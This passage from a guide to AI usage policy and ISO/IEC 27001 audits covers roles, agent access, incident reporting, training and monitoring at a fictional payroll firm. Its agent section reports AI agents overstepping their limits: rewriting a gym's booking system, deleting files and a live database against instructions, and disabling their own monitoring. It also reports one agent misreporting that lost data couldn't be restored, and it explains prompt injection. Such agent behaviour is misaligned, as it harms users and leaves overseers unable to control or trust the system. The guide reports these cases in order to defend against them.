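> You answer for any AI output you send, file or act on, as if you had written it yourself. If you can't check an output, or don't have time to, don't rely on it, and tell your team leader or the tool's owner. The tool's owner answers for whether the tool is fit for its approved uses. Whoever allows an output to go out unread answers for that decision.

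### Roles at Brackwell

Clause 5.3 of ISO/IEC 27001 requires top management to assign and communicate responsibilities and authorities for information security, including those for ensuring that the ISMS conforms to the standard and for reporting on the ISMS's performance. Control 5.2 requires the organization to define and allocate security roles according to its needs. According to *Navigating ISO 27001 Annex A Control A.5.2*, by the German certification body TÜV NORD, these roles should cover everything from approving policies to responding to incidents. Control 5.4 requires management to ensure that all personnel apply the organization's security policies and procedures.

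None of these requirements prescribes roles for AI. Brackwell assigns them as follows:

| Role | Who holds it | What they answer for | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top management | Chief executive | Filling these roles and giving their holders enough authority, time and money | Clause 5.3 |
| Policy owner | Security manager | Whether the usage policy is clear, current and consistent with other rules | Controls 5.1 and 5.2 |
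| Tool owner | For call notes, the head of support | The tool's fitness, settings and access, and stopping it if something goes wrong | Controls 5.2 and 5.9 |
| Risk owner | For risk 31, the director of customer operations | The treatment plan and the risk that remains | Clause 6.1.3 |
| Line manager | Team leaders | Whether staff know the rules and have time to follow them | Control 5.4 |
| User | Anyone using an AI tool for work | Following the rules, checking outputs and reporting problems | Controls 5.2 and 5.10 |
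| Security team | Security manager and two analysts | Assessing reports, running the response and keeping evidence | Control 5.24 |

One person can hold several roles, which is unavoidable in a small firm, but some combinations are risky. Control 5.3 requires an organization to separate conflicting duties. The head of support wanted the call-notes tool, owns it and will get credit for the hours it saves. She shouldn't also accept its risks, so the director does that. In a six-person firm, the business owner may have to both own the tool and accept its risks. The best substitute for separating those duties is to have a colleague or an outside adviser read the decision.

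The ICO relies much more on a committee. Its policy suggests that a suitable role or body, such as its Data, AI and Automation Board, be accountable for AI governance and own the AI risks. The board also logs decisions, approves exceptions in advance and verifies compliance. Day to day, product owners, who look after major products such as the ICO's Microsoft software, monitor each tool and make sure users can report problems and learn of changes.

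A board brings several kinds of expertise to a decision and continues to function when a member leaves or is away. But each member can easily assume that another has read the paperwork. And because the ICO's board approves the policy, grants exceptions to it and verifies compliance with it, it is partly checking its own decisions. A regulator with many tools and public duties may reasonably accept these drawbacks for the sake of consistency. Brackwell has only a handful of tools and does better with one named director per risk and a named deputy for when she is away. A small firm can still have a group that meets monthly to advise the director, provided that she signs the decisions.

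### When an agent acts for an employee

An employee who uses an AI agent may have nothing to check until the agent has acted. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-security agency, commented on a press report about an AI agent used to book gym classes. The agent changed the gym's booking system so that it could reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't approved this, and the agent couldn't reverse it. The user had chosen the tool but had no chance to check the result and no authority over the other customer's place on the list.

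#### Whose name is in the log

Tom, a Brackwell developer, uses a coding agent that runs under his account and can open every folder he can. On Friday the server log shows that his account deleted 312 files at 14:02. The log entry would be the same if Tom deleted the files by hand, if he told the agent to delete them, if the agent went beyond what he asked, or if something the agent read steered it. Brackwell would respond to the first with a conversation about care, the second with clearer instructions, the third with tighter access, and the fourth with an investigation into an attack.

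This undermines a basic purpose of user accounts. According to The Art of Service's *ISO 27002:2022 5.16*, the guidance on control 5.16, which covers identity management, ties each personal identity to one person so that the organization can hold that person accountable. Identities for non-human users need a separate approval process and independent oversight. ISMS.online's *What Is the Purpose of Control 5.16?* gives the same advice and adds that these identities need their own registration process. ISO/IEC wrote the guidance for things like backup programs, but it fits AI agents well. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Identity and access management* (2026) explicitly applies the controls for identifying, authorizing and monitoring users to AI agents too.

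Giving the agent its own identity, such as "coding-agent-tom", would separate its deletions from Tom's. But a separate identity creates a new problem when several people share an agent that has more access than some of them do. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, illustrates this with an agent that installs software updates. Someone outside the IT group asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, although the person asking has no right to delete them. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy".

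An agent should be able to do only what both it and the person asking are allowed to do. Suppose Brackwell's support team shares an agent that can read cases, draft replies and issue refunds. A trainee who may only read cases and draft replies can't use it to issue a refund. The log should record the identities of both the agent and the person.

Few firms can apply this everywhere yet, because it depends on the software. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to handle agents that act "on behalf of" someone, how to tie an agent's actions to a person's approval, and what should happen when an agent combines sources that a user is allowed to see separately but perhaps not together. The NCCoE, the NIST centre running the project, has since published a summary of the comments on its project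 page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It was still soliciting more comments in November 2026 and has no finished guide.

A policy should therefore require a separate identity for the agent where the product supports one. Where it doesn't, Brackwell can run the agent in a restricted folder and keep the product's own record of what the agent did. If neither is possible, the agent shouldn't access customer data.

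#### Least access

Control 5.15 requires rules on access, and control 5.18 requires the organization to grant, review and remove access rights under those rules. Control 8.2 restricts privileged rights, such as those of system administrators. These controls matter more when an agent holds the rights, because an agent can use its access hundreds of times an hour. In the Australian interviews, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues heard that even administrators with elevated permissions were using AI informally. An administrator who connects an agent to a privileged account gives it control of nearly everything.

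The five countries' guidance gives the example of an email assistant that can write to any inbox but needs only its user's. It recommends credentials that expire when the job is done and permission checks at every request. If the system checks only at start-up, an agent can keep using a permission after someone has removed it.

Booth and colleagues also ask how to set the minimum access for an agent whose actions may not be fully predictable at deployment. Brackwell can start an agent with read-only access, watch for a month what it tries and fails to do, and add rights one at a time. Bosch and colleagues propose more generally, as a hypothesis from 18 interviews, that an agent's authority should match how well the organization can contain it, trace its actions and oversee it. This helps explain why Tom's coding agent can have wide freedom in a copy of the source code, where colleagues review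 every change before release, but should have none in the live payroll database.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further and advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading would rule out coding agents at a payroll company, since its product is sensitive. Brackwell can follow the advice in substance if it judges a task's risk by what the agent can access.

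#### Approval before irreversible actions

If an agent asks permission for every action, people soon approve its requests without checking them. Suppose Brackwell's agent for tidying customer folders takes 300 actions a day. Approving them at ten seconds each would take 50 minutes, and ten seconds is too short to read a request properly. If only six of the actions are irreversible and the agent asks permission only for those, a person can spend a minute on each and finish in six minutes.

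Brackwell treats an action as irreversible if the firm couldn't undo it within an hour without anyone outside noticing. Irreversible actions include sending an email to a customer, paying an invoice, publishing a page and deleting a file that has no backup, but not moving a file to the recycle bin. Changing access rights also needs approval, because it can make every later action more dangerous.

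The people who design or run the system, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval, in line with the five countries' guidance. The approver also has to see the action itself, such as the email with its recipients and attachments, because an agent's summary may leave out the part that matters.

#### Text that steers an agent

Prompt injection through hidden instructions is much more serious with an agent than with an assistant. A language model receives its user's request and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish which parts it should follow. An email, web page or shared document can therefore influence what an agent does next, and the person who asked for a summary of the inbox may see nothing unusual.

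Filters catch some of these attacks, but the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners expect input controls to reduce the risk only partially. An organization therefore has to limit what a misled agent could do. An attacker who exploits an agent can gain access to the agent's data, services and privileges, according to the UK's NCSC, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine.

According to the programmer Simon Willison, an AI agent is especially dangerous when it can read private data, takes in text from outsiders and can send information out. Removing any one of these blocks the simplest route to a leak. Brackwell's support agent reads customers' emails and looks up their payroll cases, so it is allowed to draft replies but not send them. If someone later connects it to the outgoing mail system, the tool's owner answers for what follows, not the employee who asked for the summary.

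#### Logs, an owner and a way to stop

Control 8.15 requires logs of activities, exceptions, faults and other relevant events. For an agent, Brackwell's log should show who made the request, the instruction, what the agent read, each action it took, who approved it and the result. Investigators can't replace a missing log by repeating the request, because the agent may act differently the second time. Complete logs get very large, so the firm could keep the actions and approvals for a year and the full text for 30 days, or longer if an investigation needs it.

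The agent must not be able to change its own logs or switch off its monitoring. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Every agent also needs a named owner, including one that a developer sets up for their own use. If Tom leaves Brackwell, someone has to find his agents and either take them over or retire them. Each quarter, the firm can find them by comparing its inventory of agents with those running, and block any that aren't on the list.

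Under one of the few "must" rules in the ICO's policy, the product owner of every AI deployment must ensure there is a way to pause or stop the AI and to inform the people affected. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also advises having a way to interrupt or halt agents. A separate identity makes it simple to stop an agent, because Brackwell can disable "coding-agent-tom" and leave Tom working. If the agent uses Tom's account, the only quick way to stop it may be to lock him out too. The owner should test the stop on a harmless task, partly to see what state an interrupted job is left in. For example, an agent halted halfway through renaming 2,000 customer folders will leave staff searching under two naming systems.

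The rules for staff can be brief, because the owner handles most of this:

> Use an AI agent only if the approved list names it as an agent. Sign in the way the list describes, and never give an agent your password. Do not connect it to another system or widen its access yourself. Read every action it asks you to approve, and refuse if you don't understand it. You answer for the instructions you give and the actions you approve. If an agent does something you didn't ask for, stop it and report it.

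### AI incidents and reporting

ISO/IEC 27001 uses the terms "information security event" and "information security incident", which other standards define. In ISO/IEC 27002, an event is an occurrence that indicates a possible breach or a failure of controls, and an incident is one or more related events that can harm an organization's assets or compromise its operations. For Brackwell, an AI-related security incident is one in which the use of an AI tool harms, or could well have harmed, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information Brackwell is responsible for.

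Staff don't need to apply that definition. Control 6.8 requires a way for them to report events they observe or suspect, and control 5.25 requires the organization to assess each event and decide whether it is an incident. A support agent, for example, can report that something odd happened and leave the security team to classify it. The ICO asks its staff to flag AI concerns and incidents at the earliest opportunity to their manager "and/or the system owner". This lets staff report to someone they know, but if a manager doesn't pass the report on, it may never reach anyone who can see a pattern. Brackwell uses one button in its chat system that alerts the security team and copies in the manager.

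A support agent pastes a customer's payslip into her private chatbot account. This is an incident, because restricted information has gone to a company with no contract to protect it. If she had pasted a page of the staff handbook, the security team would probably have recorded an event, reminded her of the rule and closed it. Brackwell may have no log of either paste, because private accounts lie outside its systems. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues point out that unapproved AI use makes it harder to trace who did what and to reconstruct an incident afterwards. The agent's own report may be the only evidence, so the firm depends on her willingness to come forward.

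**A wrong answer sent to a customer** is the hardest of the three cases to classify. Treating every wrong reply as a security incident would overwhelm a team of three, and most can be fixed with an apology and a correction. Brackwell treats one as an incident if it could cause the customer to pay someone the wrong amount or miss a legal deadline, or if the same error has probably gone to other customers.

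The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose a support agent notices that the assistant has quoted last year's sick-pay rate. About 15 replies a day deal with sick pay, and the rate changed six working days ago, so around 90 customers may have the wrong figure. If she corrects only that reply, the other 89 may still have it. Each agent who sent a wrong reply answers for missing the error, and the head of support answers for the outdated document the assistant used.

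The agent's deletion of Tom's 312 files is an availability incident, even if Brackwell restores them all from a backup before anyone needs them. The deletion showed that the agent could do something it should have needed approval for, and next time there may be no backup. The security team should stop the agent, then copy its logs, the conversation and the documents it had read, and only then restore the files, because restoring them first could overwrite this evidence. Control 5.28 requires procedures for preserving such evidence.

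Nobody should take the agent's own explanation as evidence. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, despite his instructions to change nothing. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he did. At Brackwell, Tom answers for what he asked the agent to do, and the tool's owner answers for the access that made the deletion possible.

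Control 5.24 requires Brackwell to prepare for all this by defining its incident processes and roles, and control 5.26 requires it to respond according to its documented procedures. For AI, that mainly means adding a few entries to the existing plan, such as each AI vendor's contact for urgent deletion requests, who can disable each agent and how to export a conversation. The rule for staff is short:

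> Report at once if you have put information into the wrong AI tool, if a wrong AI answer has reached a customer, or if an agent has done something you didn't ask for. Report it even if you have fixed it or aren't sure it matters. Don't delete anything first. If an agent is still running, stop it.

Staff will report problems early only if doing so counts in their favour, which the firm has to settle in its disciplinary rules. The ICO also has a responsible officer regularly review all the reports for each AI deployment, so that small problems aren't overlooked.

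Control 5.27 requires Brackwell to use what it learns from incidents to strengthen its controls. The director of customer operations accepted risk 31, the pasting of payroll records into private accounts, at a likelihood of 2, "once every few years". If the security team confirms two such pastes within six months, that estimate is too low. Raising the likelihood to 4 returns the score to 16, twice the firm's limit, and she has to approve a new treatment plan.

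## Getting staff to know and follow the policy

Brackwell's new treatment plan for risk 31 depends on why two employees pasted payroll records into private accounts. One may never have seen the rule against it, in which case training would help. The other may have known the rule and broken it because a customer was waiting, in which case that employee needs a faster approved tool.

### How many employees know the rules

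*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports an online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Of those with jobs, 34% said their employer had a policy guiding the use of generative AI, 6% reported a ban, 41% said there was no policy, and 19% didn't know. Among those who used AI at work, 56% had done so without knowing whether their employer allowed it, and 48% had uploaded company information to a public tool.

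These figures are based on what employees have heard, so an employer whose policy nobody has read may count as having none. They also rely on people admitting to misuse, and Gillespie and colleagues expect that some respondents played theirs down even though the survey was anonymous.

A much smaller and newer study, *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026), reports interviews with members of eleven teams at one software company between July and September 2026. Of the 65 people who answered a direct question about the company's policy on AI and data, 41 weren't aware of any policy, 18 were unclear on the details, and only 6 said they knew the policy and followed it. The heaviest users were hardly better informed, with 31 of 36 unaware or unclear.

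The 6 out of 65 is not a compliance rate, because the question offered no answer for someone who knew the policy and ignored it. Such a person had to claim either not to know the policy or to follow it, and the interviewer was a colleague. The study also doesn't establish that the company had a policy, so some of the 41 may have been right.

In September 2026, the NCSC cited a figure of 71% for unapproved AI use among UK employees. It comes from a survey of 2,003 people that Censuswide conducted for Microsoft in October 2025. According to Microsoft's *Rise in 'Shadow AI' tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*, 51% used such tools every week. Microsoft sells the kind of tool it recommends as the remedy. More importantly, 28% said their company offered no approved tool, so some of this use may have broken no rule. A Thomson Reuters survey that Butler cites put the share of professionals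 using unsanctioned tools at 34%. The two figures are too far apart for Brackwell to copy either into its risk assessment.

Nirschl and colleagues surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT for work, of whom 103 reported that their employers had AI rules and 121 reported none or knew of none. Each participant judged eleven statements about how ChatGPT handles data, and on average they got 36% right. Nine in ten wrongly believed that OpenAI guaranteed to anonymize their personal information. People who reported rules did better, but the correlation of 0.15 works out to only about five percentage points, or just over half a statement out of eleven.

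Even that small difference may not come from the rules. Nirschl and colleagues acknowledge that employers who worry about privacy may both write rules and hire people who already know more. Their sample was also young, with 174 of the 224 under 35, and they collected the data when ChatGPT's business plans were only months old.

Many employers provide generative AI tools without written policies on using them. Giray and colleagues found that among 132 software practitioners whose employers supported their use of generative AI, 81% had access to tools, 45% had training and 41% had written policies.

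### Bans and approved alternatives

The usual argument against banning AI depends on four claims: staff want AI enough to break a ban, the employer can't block every tool, staff will switch to an approved tool if they get one, and the approved tool's remaining risk is smaller than the risk of hidden use. A ban may be the better choice where any of these is false.

**Some staff will break a ban.** Gillespie and colleagues found that 67% of AI users whose employers banned generative AI reported breaking policies or uploading company or copyrighted material to public tools. The share was 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. They suggest that bans may be ineffective, but these percentages cover only employees who use AI, and an effective ban would reduce their number. For example, if 60 of every 100 employees use AI under a guiding policy and 56% of them misuse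 it, about 34 people misuse it. If only 20 of every 100 use it under a ban and 67% of them misuse it, about 13 do. The survey results are consistent with bans reducing misuse as well as with bans failing.

Interviews give more direct evidence. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision software professionals, five of the eight participants whose employers had banned AI tools used them secretly. Eight is a small sample, and these participants had more to gain from the tools than most people. However, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues report that one of their 27 Australian operators saw no unapproved AI use, and credited early blocking of every tool it hadn't approved. A senior manager may not know what staff do on their phones, but this is some evidence that strict blocking can reduce use.

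**The employer can't block every tool.** Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC's David Chismon has made this point, and the agency advises organizations to reduce shadow AI rather than try to eliminate it. Nirschl and colleagues add that staff who can't reach ChatGPT may turn to a less trustworthy tool, though they didn't test this. A partial block can still be useful. Blocking the twenty best-known chatbots would stop an employee who only wants a quick answer, even if a more determined colleague finds another.

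Only some staff will switch to an approved tool. In the Microsoft survey, 41% said they used consumer tools because they were used to them in their private lives, and buying a licence for a different product won't change that habit. In the Australian interviews, unapproved use continued after official tools arrived. The NCSC, quoted in ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*, expects the same wherever security policies "cannot meet business needs". A firm gets the best results by licensing a product that staff already know and making it as easy to open as the private version.

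An approved AI tool is a smaller risk to confidentiality than private chatbots if its contract and settings are sound. It can be a larger risk to integrity, because staff use a licensed tool much more. Suppose 1% of AI drafts contain a serious error. Ten agents who each use a private chatbot for five replies a day produce one such draft every two days. An approved assistant that drafts 2,000 replies a day produces 20 a day. An employer that can't pay for staff to check the drafts shouldn't license the tool for customer replies.

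The argument is therefore strong for Brackwell, whose support agents work in a browser all day and have good reasons to want help. It is weak for a company that scans sealed court files in a room without phones, on computers with no internet connection. A ban there is easy to enforce and barely inconveniences staff, while one leak could end the contract. A ban also makes sense for work on behalf of a client whose contract forbids AI, or for a few weeks after a serious breach, as in Eindhoven, while the employer finds a safe tool. A temporary ban should have an end date, or staff will stop expecting the approved tool and find their own.

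### One page of rules

Brackwell's rules on tools, data, checking, agents and reporting come to nearly 600 words, without the lists they refer to. Few support agents will reread all that with a customer on the phone. Brackwell therefore puts what everyone must know on one page and moves the details into numbered annexes:

> **Using AI tools at Brackwell**
>
> 1. You must use an approved AI tool (Annex 1), signed in with your Brackwell account, for anything that isn't public.
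> 2. You must look up the information in the data table (Annex 2) before you enter it.
> 3. You must never enter a password or access key.
> 4. Before you send, file or act on AI output, you must compare every name, amount, date and rule in it with the source (Annex 3).
> 5. You must not use the company assistant to score, rank or reject job applicants.
> 6. You must not connect an AI tool to another system, or use an agent, unless Annex 1 allows it.
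> 7. You must report it at once if information goes into the wrong tool, a wrong answer reaches a customer or an agent does something you didn't ask for. Nobody will face discipline for an honest mistake they report promptly.
>
> You should try the company assistant before you look for another tool, and tell the security manager if it can't do the job.
>
> If you can't do your work within these rules, ask for an exception. If no rule covers what you want to do, ask first.

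The chief executive approves this page. The annexes change more often, and other people can approve them:

| Part | Contents | Who approves a change |
|---|---|---|
| Page one | Rules for everyone | Chief executive |
| Annex 1 | Approved tools, accounts and uses | Security manager, with the tool's owner |
| Annex 2 | Which information may go into which tools | Security manager, with the risk owner |
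| Annex 3 | How to check output and supervise agents | Head of support, with the security manager |

Brackwell numbers its annexes so that nobody confuses them with Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001.

Under this arrangement, someone could loosen the policy without the chief executive's knowledge by editing an annex, for example by changing Annex 2 to allow payroll records in private accounts. The chief executive should therefore set limits on the annexes when approving the policy, such as "Annex 2 may never allow restricted information in a private account".

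#### "Must" and "should"

Brackwell uses "must" for rules it will enforce and "should" for advice that staff can ignore without breaking a rule. For each "must", the security manager asks how the firm would notice a breach and who would act on it. If she has no answer, she changes the word to "should" or deletes the sentence. When everyone ignores a "must", staff learn to treat the others as optional too, and an auditor can raise it as a finding.

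#### From "use AI responsibly" to a testable rule

If a policy only requires staff to "use AI responsibly", two managers can disagree about whether someone followed it, and neither can show that the other is wrong. For example, a support agent might enter a masked payroll record into the company assistant and send its answer to a customer without reading it. One manager might call this responsible because no personal details left the firm, while another might call it careless because the agent didn't check the answer.

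A testable rule specifies who must do what, when, and what record it leaves. Brackwell could write:

> Before you send a customer a reply that the company assistant drafted, compare every amount and date in it with the customer's payroll record, then click "checked".

The head of support can test whether agents compare drafts with payroll records by opening 20 of last week's replies and the matching records. She can see who clicked and whether the amounts agree. The system's timestamps also help, because an agent who clicks four seconds after opening a long draft hasn't compared it with the record.

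Other common phrases can be rewritten in the same way:

| Vague clause | Testable rule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Protect sensitive data | Enter payroll records only into a tool whose entry in Annex 1 names them | Blocked pastes, incident reports |
| Keep a human in the loop | Open and approve each email an agent has drafted before it leaves the company | The agent's approval log |
| Be transparent about AI | Mark an AI-drafted case note "not checked" until someone has checked it | Labels in the case system |

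When rules are specific, staff may assume that anything the page leaves out is allowed. Brackwell's last line, "ask first", covers some of these gaps, provided someone answers within a day.

### Approval, acknowledgement and review

Control 5.1 of ISO/IEC 27001 requires management to approve topic-specific policies. The organization must publish them, communicate them to the relevant people, get their acknowledgement, and review the policies at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. A draft AI usage policy that the security manager emailed to staff does not meet these requirements, even if everyone follows it.

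Clause 7.5 covers document control. Every part of the policy needs a title, a date and someone's approval, and staff need to be able to find the current version. Brackwell publishes the page in one place and links to it from the assistant's start screen and the support console, because an attachment in an old email will go out of date. It also keeps old versions, because if an agent pasted a contract on 3 March and the data table changed on 10 March, the firm has to know which rule applied to her.

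An employee can click to sign the policy without understanding it, so Brackwell asks five questions on the same screen, such as "A customer emails you her payslip. Which of these tools may you put it into?" Following Nirschl and colleagues, it offers "not sure" as an answer and counts it as wrong, so that guessing doesn't hide confusion. If 70 of the 200 employees get the same question wrong, the security manager should rewrite the rule rather than send 70 reminders.

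Brackwell asks everyone to acknowledge a new version of page one, but notifies only the affected staff when an annex changes. If all 200 employees had to acknowledge every new tool, most would soon click through without reading.

The firm reviews the whole policy once a year, or sooner if there is a serious incident, a new kind of tool or a change in the law. A review can end with no changes, as long as the security manager records the date and what she considered.

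### Training

Clause 7.3 requires general awareness, and Control 6.3 adds training and regular updates relevant to people's jobs. For people whose work affects information security, Clause 7.2 also requires the organization to decide what competence they need, make sure they have it and keep evidence. Every Brackwell employee needs to know rule 2. The agents who check AI-drafted advice also need to be able to spot a wrong pension deduction, which they won't learn from a slideshow on AI.

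Training in AI doesn't automatically make people more careful. Gillespie and colleagues found that 63% of employees with AI training or education reported complacent or inappropriate use, against 46% of those without. The gap remained after accounting for how often people used AI. Trained employees were also more likely to question AI output regularly (53% against 40%). The survey counted any AI education, so many trained employees may never have been taught their employer's rules. They may be overconfident, or just better at recognizing their own misuse. Either way, a course on writing good prompts doesn't replace training on what information staff may enter into AI tools.

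Nirschl and colleagues recommend mandatory training built on realistic cases, including useful ways to use AI. At Brackwell, each support agent gets six old tickets and decides which tool to use, what to remove from the ticket beforehand and what to check in the answer. The trainer then discusses the tickets they disagreed on.

Staff also learn from each other, often without their employer knowing. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) cites a survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 53% of employees didn't tell their employer that they used generative AI. At Brackwell, an agent spends ten minutes of each monthly team meeting showing how she used the assistant, including her mistakes. If she describes a risky shortcut, the team leader can correct it for everyone.

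The firm can test whether its training works, which it can't learn from surveys of other companies. It draws lots so that 18 of the 35 support agents attend in March and the other 17 in June, then counts how often the data-loss software blocks each group in April and May. Suppose the trained agents cause 4 blocks and the others 11. Because the firm assigned the groups by lot, the training is a likely explanation for the gap. But chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in eight, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

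### Exceptions with an end date

A developer wants to try an unapproved coding tool for two weeks on a prototype that contains no customer data. Brackwell's exception form asks what he needs, why the approved tool won't do, what information is involved and what he will do to limit the risk. The risk owner decides within two working days and sets an expiry date if the request is approved. On that date the developer stops using the tool, or it goes through normal approval.

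An exception with no expiry date becomes a permanent rule for one person. If exceptions aren't recorded in a register, nobody notices when many people have the same one, which would be a good reason to approve the tool or change the rule. *Spotlight on shadow IT* (Simon B, 2023), an NCSC post about unapproved technology in general, recommends building a culture in which staff can say openly that a policy stops them from working effectively. An exception form gives staff a way to do this.

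Some staff need an AI tool permanently. One participant in the study of blind and low-vision professionals said they couldn't work through a series of buttons to find a chat message while a whole meeting waited. If a blind developer at Brackwell needs an AI tool that reads his screen aloud, UK equality law may require the firm to make reasonable adjustments for him. Having to justify his disability again every three months would be humiliating. Brackwell should assess the tool, which may have access to customer records on his screen, and add it to Annex 1 for his use. The review date would then apply to the vendor's terms, not to his need for the tool.

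### Discipline

Control 6.4 requires organizations to set up and communicate a formal disciplinary process for people who violate the security policy. ISO/IEC 27002 recommends verifying the violation first, then responding in proportion to its gravity, considering whether it was deliberate, whether it was a first offence and whether the person was properly trained.

| What happened | Brackwell's response |
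|---|---|
| An agent pastes a payslip into the wrong tool and reports it within the hour | Fix the problem and thank her |
| The firm discovers a first breach that the employee didn't report | A conversation with the team leader, and training |
| An employee repeats the breach after that conversation | A formal warning |
| Someone deletes a conversation to hide a breach, or sells customer data | A formal investigation, which may end in dismissal |

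Brackwell must keep the promise in rule 7 even when a mistake is expensive. If it disciplines one agent who reported herself, her colleagues will learn from that rather than from the policy.

Managers also have to apply the rules evenly. One participant in the study of blind and low-vision professionals, who sometimes supervises other employees, had "turned a blind eye" to AI use several times because the work seemed better. That is understandable, but an employee whose team leader has tolerated private accounts for a year has a fair complaint if the firm then issues a warning for using one. Before enforcing a new policy, Brackwell gives staff a month to declare, without consequences, the tools they use. The firm learns which tools they need, and staff can no longer excuse later breaches by saying that everyone knew.

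### Monitoring and its limits

The controls on logging (8.15), monitoring (8.16) and web filtering (8.23) are relevant to how staff use AI. Control 8.23 concerns malicious websites, but the same filter can help with AI tools. When a Brackwell employee opens an unapproved chatbot, the filter shows a page with a link to the company assistant and a reminder that only public information may go into the chatbot. She can then continue, because the data table allows that.

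A web filter's log typically shows which site someone visited and when, but not what they typed. It may also fail to distinguish a private account from a company account on the same site, unless the vendor offers a way to restrict sign-ins. Seeing what people typed requires software that inspects their traffic or laptops, which intrudes much more on their privacy.

UK data protection law allows an employer to monitor staff only if it has a lawful basis, tells them what it does and collects no more than it needs. Intrusive monitoring usually requires an impact assessment first. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of an employee dismissed after his company read his private messages on a work messaging account. It ruled that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy, partly because they hadn't established whether he knew in advance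 that the employer might read the content. Some countries add further conditions. In Germany, a works council representing the staff has a say before the employer introduces software that can monitor them.

Gillespie and colleagues warn that monitoring can also reduce trust at work if employees take it as a sign that management distrusts them. An employee who believes her manager reads every prompt may use AI on her phone instead.

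Brackwell therefore starts with weekly counts of each team's visits to AI sites, without names. If the support team's visits triple, its leader asks the team what the approved assistant can't do. A security analyst looks at a named person's records only after restricted data is blocked or an incident is reported, and the security manager records the reason. Line managers can't see the logs. The firm deletes them after 90 days unless an investigation needs them, and a notice linked from the policy explains all this to staff.

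Monitoring finds only some unapproved tools, because staff can also use AI on devices and connections that the employer doesn't control. Brackwell can estimate the rest with a survey that makes it safe to answer honestly. Each of the 200 employees privately tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes", and those who get tails answer truthfully whether they have put a payroll record into a private account this year. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission or the result of getting heads.

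Suppose 120 of 200 people answer "yes". About 100 of those answers come from the coin, so about 20 of the 100 or so people who answered truthfully said yes, which is 20%. The coin makes this estimate imprecise. With 200 people, the true share could plausibly be from 6% to 34%, and with 2,000 the range would narrow to 16% to 24%. But even 6% would mean about 12 employees in a single year, far more than the "once every few years" that the director accepted for risk 31.

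## How an AI usage policy is audited

An auditor reads documents, checks logs, talks to a few staff and compares what she finds with ISO/IEC 27001 and with Brackwell's own rules. She has no survey showing how many Brackwell employees have pasted payroll records into private accounts. Firms often overlook that they can receive a finding when staff break a company rule, even if the standard never required that rule.

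### Audits over a three-year cycle

Clause 9.2 of ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organization to conduct internal audits at planned intervals. The audit must establish whether the ISMS conforms to the organization's own requirements and to the standard, and whether it works in practice. Auditors must be objective and impartial, so Brackwell's security manager can't audit the AI policy she wrote. Brackwell trains a colleague from the finance team to do it. A six-person firm may have nobody suitable, in which case it can pay an outsider for a day.

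An outside certification body carries out the certification audit. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a clause-by-clause summary from an American accreditation body, describes the audit's two stages. In stage 1, the auditors review the documented system and judge whether the client is ready. They would notice if the risk assessment ignored AI or if nobody had approved the usage policy. In stage 2, they visit and evaluate whether the system works. A firm that had just finished a good AI policy might get through stage 1 but struggle in stage 2, because it would have no record of anyone following the policy.

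A certificate normally lasts three years. The certification body carries out a surveillance audit at least once every calendar year, the first within 12 months of its decision to certify, and a recertification audit before the certificate expires. A surveillance audit need not cover the whole system, but it must include internal audits, management review, earlier nonconformities, complaints and any changes. Brackwell introduced its AI rules in the middle of a cycle, so its auditor will treat them as a change, and she may examine them closely or only briefly this year. A customer complaint can lead to an earlier visit, because certification bodies may investigate complaints at short notice.

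### What governs the auditors

National accreditation bodies check that certification bodies meet two standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers audits of all management systems, including those for quality, the environment and security. ISO/IEC 27006-1 adds requirements for information security, including auditors' competence and the minimum length of an audit. CQI's *Updated ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024 giving confidence in certification* (2024), in which co-editor Steve Watkins explains the current edition, describes it as a limited revision. IAF's *Transition Requirements for ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024* (2024), from an international association of accreditation bodies, gave certification bodies until 31 March 2026 to use the new edition for all clients.

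The certification auditor may not suggest the cause of a problem or its solution, because she would then be auditing her own advice. An internal auditor can recommend fixes, so the internal audit is the better place for Brackwell to ask for help. The people who carried out the certification audit may not decide on certification. Brackwell learns the auditors' names in advance, and can ask about their background and object to one of them.

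Annex E of ISO/IEC 27006-1 is a table on how to review each of the 93 controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001. For each control, it lists possible evidence and indicates whether an auditor might test a system or inspect something visually. ISO (2024) labels the annex "informative", meaning it is guidance, so an auditor can accept other evidence, and Brackwell can't demand that she stop once she has seen what the table suggests. None of the 93 controls mentions AI, so she has to work out for herself that control 5.10 covers a chatbot and that 5.9 covers the list of approved tools.

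### Evidence and findings

Audit evidence is verifiable information that bears on a requirement. ISO 19011, the general guidelines for auditing management systems, defines it as "records, statements of fact or other information" (ISO, 2026). A support agent's statement that she always checks AI drafts is some evidence, but it becomes much stronger once the auditor has seen the case system's record of when the agent opened the payslip. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2025), the draft of the current edition, lets the auditor judge how far to rely on information that she can verify only weakly.

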